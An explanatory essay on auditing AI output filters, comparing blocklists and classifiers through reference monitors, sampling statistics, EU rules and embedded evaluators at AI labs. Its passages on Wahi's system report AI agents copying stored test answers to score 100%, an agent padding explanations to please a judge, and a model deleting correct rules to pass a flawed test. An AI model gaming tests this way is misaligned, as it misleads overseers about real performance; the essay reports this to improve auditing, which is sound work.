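A daily cap on transfers is easy to audit because the rule is a single comparison and the payment service can record every number that goes into it. Word lists and other fixed rules share some of this advantage if the operator keeps good records.

### Replaying a block

Suppose a customer complains that a bank's assistant withheld an answer on 3 March. If the bank has kept the drafted reply and every version of its rules, an auditor can run the draft through the version in force that day and get the same result. The filter reports which rule matched, say number 212. A comparison with the previous version shows that the bank added rule 212 on 28 February, and the change log names the employee who approved it. The customer can then dispute a specific decision with a person who can reverse it.

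An operator can replay a classifier's verdicts too, if it keeps the old versions. But the customer sees only a category and a score, instead of a criterion. Comparing versions is less informative, because retraining may change millions of weights, and nobody can tell from those changes which replies will get a different verdict. When the classifier makes a mistake, the people who wrote the policy, labelled the examples and set the threshold can each blame somebody else.

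To replay a rule's decision, an auditor needs everything the rule depended on. For the cap, that includes the recipient's running total at the moment of the transfer. For some SpamAssassin rules, it includes outside lists of bad senders, and not all old versions of those lists survive.

### The reference monitor

Computer security has had a checklist for such mechanisms since 1972, when James Anderson wrote the *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force. Anderson described a "reference monitor", which checks every attempt by a program to use data or equipment against a record of what that program may do. The mechanism that does the checking must be tamper-proof, run on every attempt, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

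| Check | Always invoked? | Tamper-proof? | Small enough to analyse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's chatbot filter | no, text passes unfiltered if the filter is down | out of the chatbot user's reach | no, it relies on trained classifiers |
| AgentTrust's first version, rules only | only for actions sent through it | no, it shares a process with the agent's software | probably, at 170 rules |
| Transfer cap at the payment service | yes, for transfers through that service | yes, if the agent's credential can't change limits | yes |

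The third requirement applies to the mechanism, so a filter with a long list can still meet it. The code that searches a reply for listed strings can be as short for 10,000 entries as for ten. Even a mechanism built to be checked can contain mistakes, as the bugs in Lean's kernel showed.

Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor don't cover whether the policy it enforces is a good one. A monitor that meets all of them but enforces only a list of swear words will reliably block those words, but no other harmful output.

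### Ten thousand entries or 3,000 samples

Suppose the bank's blocklist has 10,000 entries. An auditor can quickly put each one into a sample reply and confirm that the filter blocks it. To conclude that the filter would block the entries in any other reply, the auditor also has to read the matching code, for instance to see what happens when an entry is split across two pieces of a streamed reply. If the code is correct, the miss rate for listed strings is zero.

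No auditor can test a classifier on every possible reply, so the usual method is to take a random sample of harmful replies and count the misses. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of finding no misses in *n* independent samples is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 3,000 samples without a miss, the bound is 0.0998%, or about one in 1,000. A single miss would raise it to about 0.16%.

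| Harmful samples, no misses | Upper bound on the miss rate | Misses this allows per million harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99% | about 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | about 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | about 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | about 1 |

The bank's assistant drafts about 100 harmful replies a week, so a miss rate of 0.1% would mean roughly five misses a year. A service that drafted a million harmful replies a day could pass the same audit and still let through 1,000 of them daily.

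Collecting the samples also takes a long time. If 1% of replies are harmful, people have to read about 300,000 random replies to find 3,000 harmful ones. At 30 seconds each, that is 2,500 hours of work. They can't save time by reading only the replies that the filter blocked, because all of its misses are among the replies it let through.

The two audits test different claims. Testing every entry on the list shows with certainty that the filter catches those phrases, while sampling the classifier's results puts a statistical limit on how often it misses harmful replies, which is the failure the bank cares about. The bank's hypothetical rule of 200 exact phrases would pass the first audit perfectly, yet it misses 30% of harmful replies, or about 900 of the 3,000 random samples.

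That limit holds only for outputs like the ones in the sample. Suppose the classifier misses every reply in one unusual style, which makes up 0.05% of harmful replies. The chance that a random sample of 3,000 harmful replies includes none in that style is 0.9995³⁰⁰⁰, or about 22%. The audit would report a miss rate below 0.1%, which would be correct, but an adversary who discovered the style and could get the model to write in it would succeed every time. A larger random sample would make the audit more likely to detect this weakness, but it wouldn't measure how hard the weakness is for an adversary to find.

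### Publishing a list or keeping it secret

Publishing a blocklist helps people evade it, because they can see what is missing from it. If the operator keeps the list secret, as Chinese chatbot companies do, the public can't check what it is for.

How much an operator loses by publishing a rule depends on how easily an adversary can substitute something the rule allows. The bank's SPF record is public, and a forger who reads it learns which machines may send the bank's mail but doesn't gain control of them. Publishing a list of banned words helps an adversary much more, because choosing another word is easy. Keeping such a list secret protects it only partly, though. Without seeing any company's list, Ablove and colleagues identified many of the terms that Chinese chatbots block.

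A partial solution is to publish a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the whole list. Nobody can feasibly recover a long list from its fingerprint or make a different list with the same fingerprint. An inspector who receives the list in confidence can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the bank has not altered the list since publishing the fingerprint. The inspector still has to check that the filter uses that list, and the public still relies on the inspector's opinion of its contents.

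### Large rule sets and audit scores

A filter that blocks a reply on any match stays simple as its list grows, because no entry can cancel another. Adding exceptions or offsetting scores removes that simplicity. Ten thousand interacting rules form almost 50 million pairs, which a program could test, but also about 167 billion groups of three. An auditor could read every rule and still fail to predict the verdict on an ordinary reply.

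Even a small set of rules can contradict itself. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one AI model repeatedly rewrites the instructions of another, mostly for reviewing contracts. The first model's guidelines let it add up to three worked examples at a time, but a separate program rejected any change with more than one, and two changes failed for this reason. The developers could easily fix this by generating the guidelines and the program's limits from one file.

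Fixed rules can also make passing the audit the aim. For example, a provider can reach China's reference figure of 10,000 keywords by adding variant spellings. Wahi reports a more literal case, in which AI agents found stored answers to a test and copied them. They scored 100% on 47 contract cases, but the same software scored 68.1% without access to the answers.

A mistake in the test exposed them, because the expected answer to one case called a full stop in a standard preamble a fatal breach of the rules, which no honest review would conclude. Wahi now plants such "canary cases" so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. Inspectors of output filters could likewise include a few test items with deliberately wrong labels. A provider whose filter agreed with every label would probably have seen the labels in advance, although a careful cheat could deliberately disagree with the wrong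 ones.

A readable rule can also test the wrong thing. In Wahi's system, a program converted human reviewers' records into labels by looking for a particular string. If the string was absent, the program labelled the contract clause compliant, even when the reviewer's comment said the opposite. When an AI agent correctly reported that an agreement lacked required tax clauses, the test marked it wrong. The model that rewrote the instructions responded by deleting the correct tax rules.

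An auditor who read only the code might have approved it, because searching for a string is a reasonable way to read a form. Comparing a few labels with the comments beside them makes the error obvious. Auditors of fixed rules therefore need samples as well as the rules.

### Fixed checks with a model as adviser

Some decisions are too varied for fixed rules, while model judges are too unreliable to have the last word. Wahi tries to combine the two. Each proposed change to the instructions goes through the following steps:

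1. A program checks the number of edits and examples, looks for text that tells the agent to read files or run commands, and confirms that the output format is unchanged.
2. A model called the Teacher judges whether the change is sensible and general.
3. If both approve, the system applies the change and repeats the tests.
4. If the pass rate has fallen, the system restores the old instructions.

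The Teacher can reject a change that the program accepts, but it can't rescue one that the program rejects.

The case against letting a model decide alone is fairly strong. A model judge scored code 4 out of 5 for robustness even though the code would run out of memory under sustained load. A human expert scored it 1. The judge also praised a program's error handling as defensive when the program silently discarded every error. In another test, a model rewrote an agent's instructions so that the agent filled its explanations with terms that the judge scored highly. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects.

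Rewriting the judge's instructions didn't help. At first, its scores exactly matched the reference scores for 46.3% of 54 collections of code, and the figure stayed between 42.6% and 46.3% through four revisions. It rose to 51.9% when the developers made the judge write its reasons before its score. Wahi concludes that constraints on what a model can do work better than advice. This may be right, but the judge matched only three more collections than at the start, and each version was run only once. In addition, the reference scores for 39 of the 54 collections came from a model.

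Over roughly 50 rounds of changes, Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals by fixed checks:

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| Pass rate fell after the change | 6 |
| Change told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| Too many examples | 2 |
| Scoring instructions replaced by a placeholder | 1 |
| Agent passed an impossible case | 1 |

The first row is the best evidence for the design, because the Teacher had approved all six changes, including one that cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

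The total of 13 is less convincing. The two changes with too many examples were within the model's own guidelines, so they may have been false blocks. The placeholder should not count as a success. In that incident, the judge stopped producing usable scores and the software filled in a 3 out of 5 each time. Because 3 happened to be closer to the human average, the fixed selection rule chose the broken version, and a person had to find the mistake. The paper also doesn't report how many good changes the checks rejected, or what would have happened without the checks.

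The final check also depends partly on model judges. For contract work, a model judges whether each answer passes, and the fixed rule only compares the resulting totals. An auditor can reproduce that comparison exactly, but the totals may still be unreliable because they depend on the model's judgments.

The same division of authority can work for output filters. If a reply needs approval from both a word rule and a model, the pair will miss no more harmful replies than whichever filter misses fewer, but will block at least as many harmless ones as whichever blocks more. Suppose the bank's rule misses 30 harmful replies a week and blocks 150 harmless ones, and the bank adds a model that misses 10 and blocks 100. Together they would miss between 0 and 10 harmful replies and block between 150 and 250 harmless ones, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

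Letting the model overrule the word rule would reduce false blocks, but anyone who could mislead the model could then get past both the model and the rule. For payments, it is safer to let the model hold a suspicious transfer for review but not release one that exceeds the cap.

A model adviser's feedback also helps the system it judges learn how to pass. In Wahi's design, the rewriting model gets up to three attempts and retains the Teacher's objections between them. Wahi acknowledges that a change that passes on the third attempt may be better, or may only be more likely to get the Teacher's approval.

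### European duties on reasons and logs

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since 17 February 2024, requires companies that host users' content to give a user a statement of specific reasons when they remove or restrict a post as illegal or against their terms. The statement must include the facts, the legal provision or contract term, and any use of automated tools. Online platforms, except small ones, must also send these statements to a public database run by the European Commission.

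A fixed rule makes part of the explanation easy, since the platform can record the matching text and the term of service that the rule enforces. A platform that uses a classifier can name the term and disclose that the decision was automated, but may struggle to explain why a particular post broke the term. Neither kind of filter guarantees a sensible explanation. When a word list blocks a post by mistake, it is still true that the post contained a listed word. The Act therefore also requires platforms to have qualified staff supervise complaint handling, rather than automate it entirely.

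Article 17 exempts deceptive bulk advertising, so spammers have no right to learn which rule flagged their messages. It covers content that users provide, so it fits poorly when a filter withholds a chatbot's reply.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, to record events automatically. The companies that supply and use these systems must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The Act lists the exact fields a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, so another system's log could meet the requirement without including everything an auditor needs to replay a verdict, such as the version of each rule. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

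The logging duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. On that timetable, a bank doesn't yet have to keep these logs for its credit-scoring system.

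The duties probably wouldn't apply to the bank's chat filter even then. Answering questions about failed transfers is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the entry on credit scoring excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. Also, a filter that only applies rules written by people generally doesn't count as an AI system under the Act.

### Evaluators inside the company

Companies can also let outsiders examine their systems from within. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving employee-like access to staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic is doing this because it wants to be publicly accountable, but publishing some of the relevant information could help malicious actors or competitors. Blocklists involve the same conflict between secrecy and publication.

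Auditors with inside access can answer questions that they could not answer by testing a finished product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs. In Anderson's terms, this is whether the check is always invoked. An outsider who sends test prompts to a public chatbot learns nothing about an internal version that has no filter.

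According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to having resident bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and covers work with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the terms of their pilots.

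| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | six staff, with tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic can require redactions in set categories and decides what belongs in them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
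| Transluce at OpenAI | six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It takes no payment from OpenAI and will report which requests for further access the company refused. The unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

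Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The post also quotes Apollo Research's terms, under which Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

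METR's first results from Anthropic show both the benefits and the drawbacks of inside access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR reached this view using a private version of the risk report and other unpublished data.

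Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and describe what was missing. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same documents might have disagreed.

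Anyone with a copy of a blocklist can repeat an audit of it, but the audit shows only whether the filter blocks certain strings. Embedded evaluators can investigate whether a company's safeguards work as a whole, but the public has to trust six people's judgement and the company's choice of redactions. The two methods can support each other. An evaluator inside the bank could confirm that every transfer goes through the payment service, and outsiders could then check the published rule for themselves.

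Evaluators' independence is still unsettled. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) noted that there was no agreed system for funding evaluators or deciding what they may see and how they should report it. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could help.
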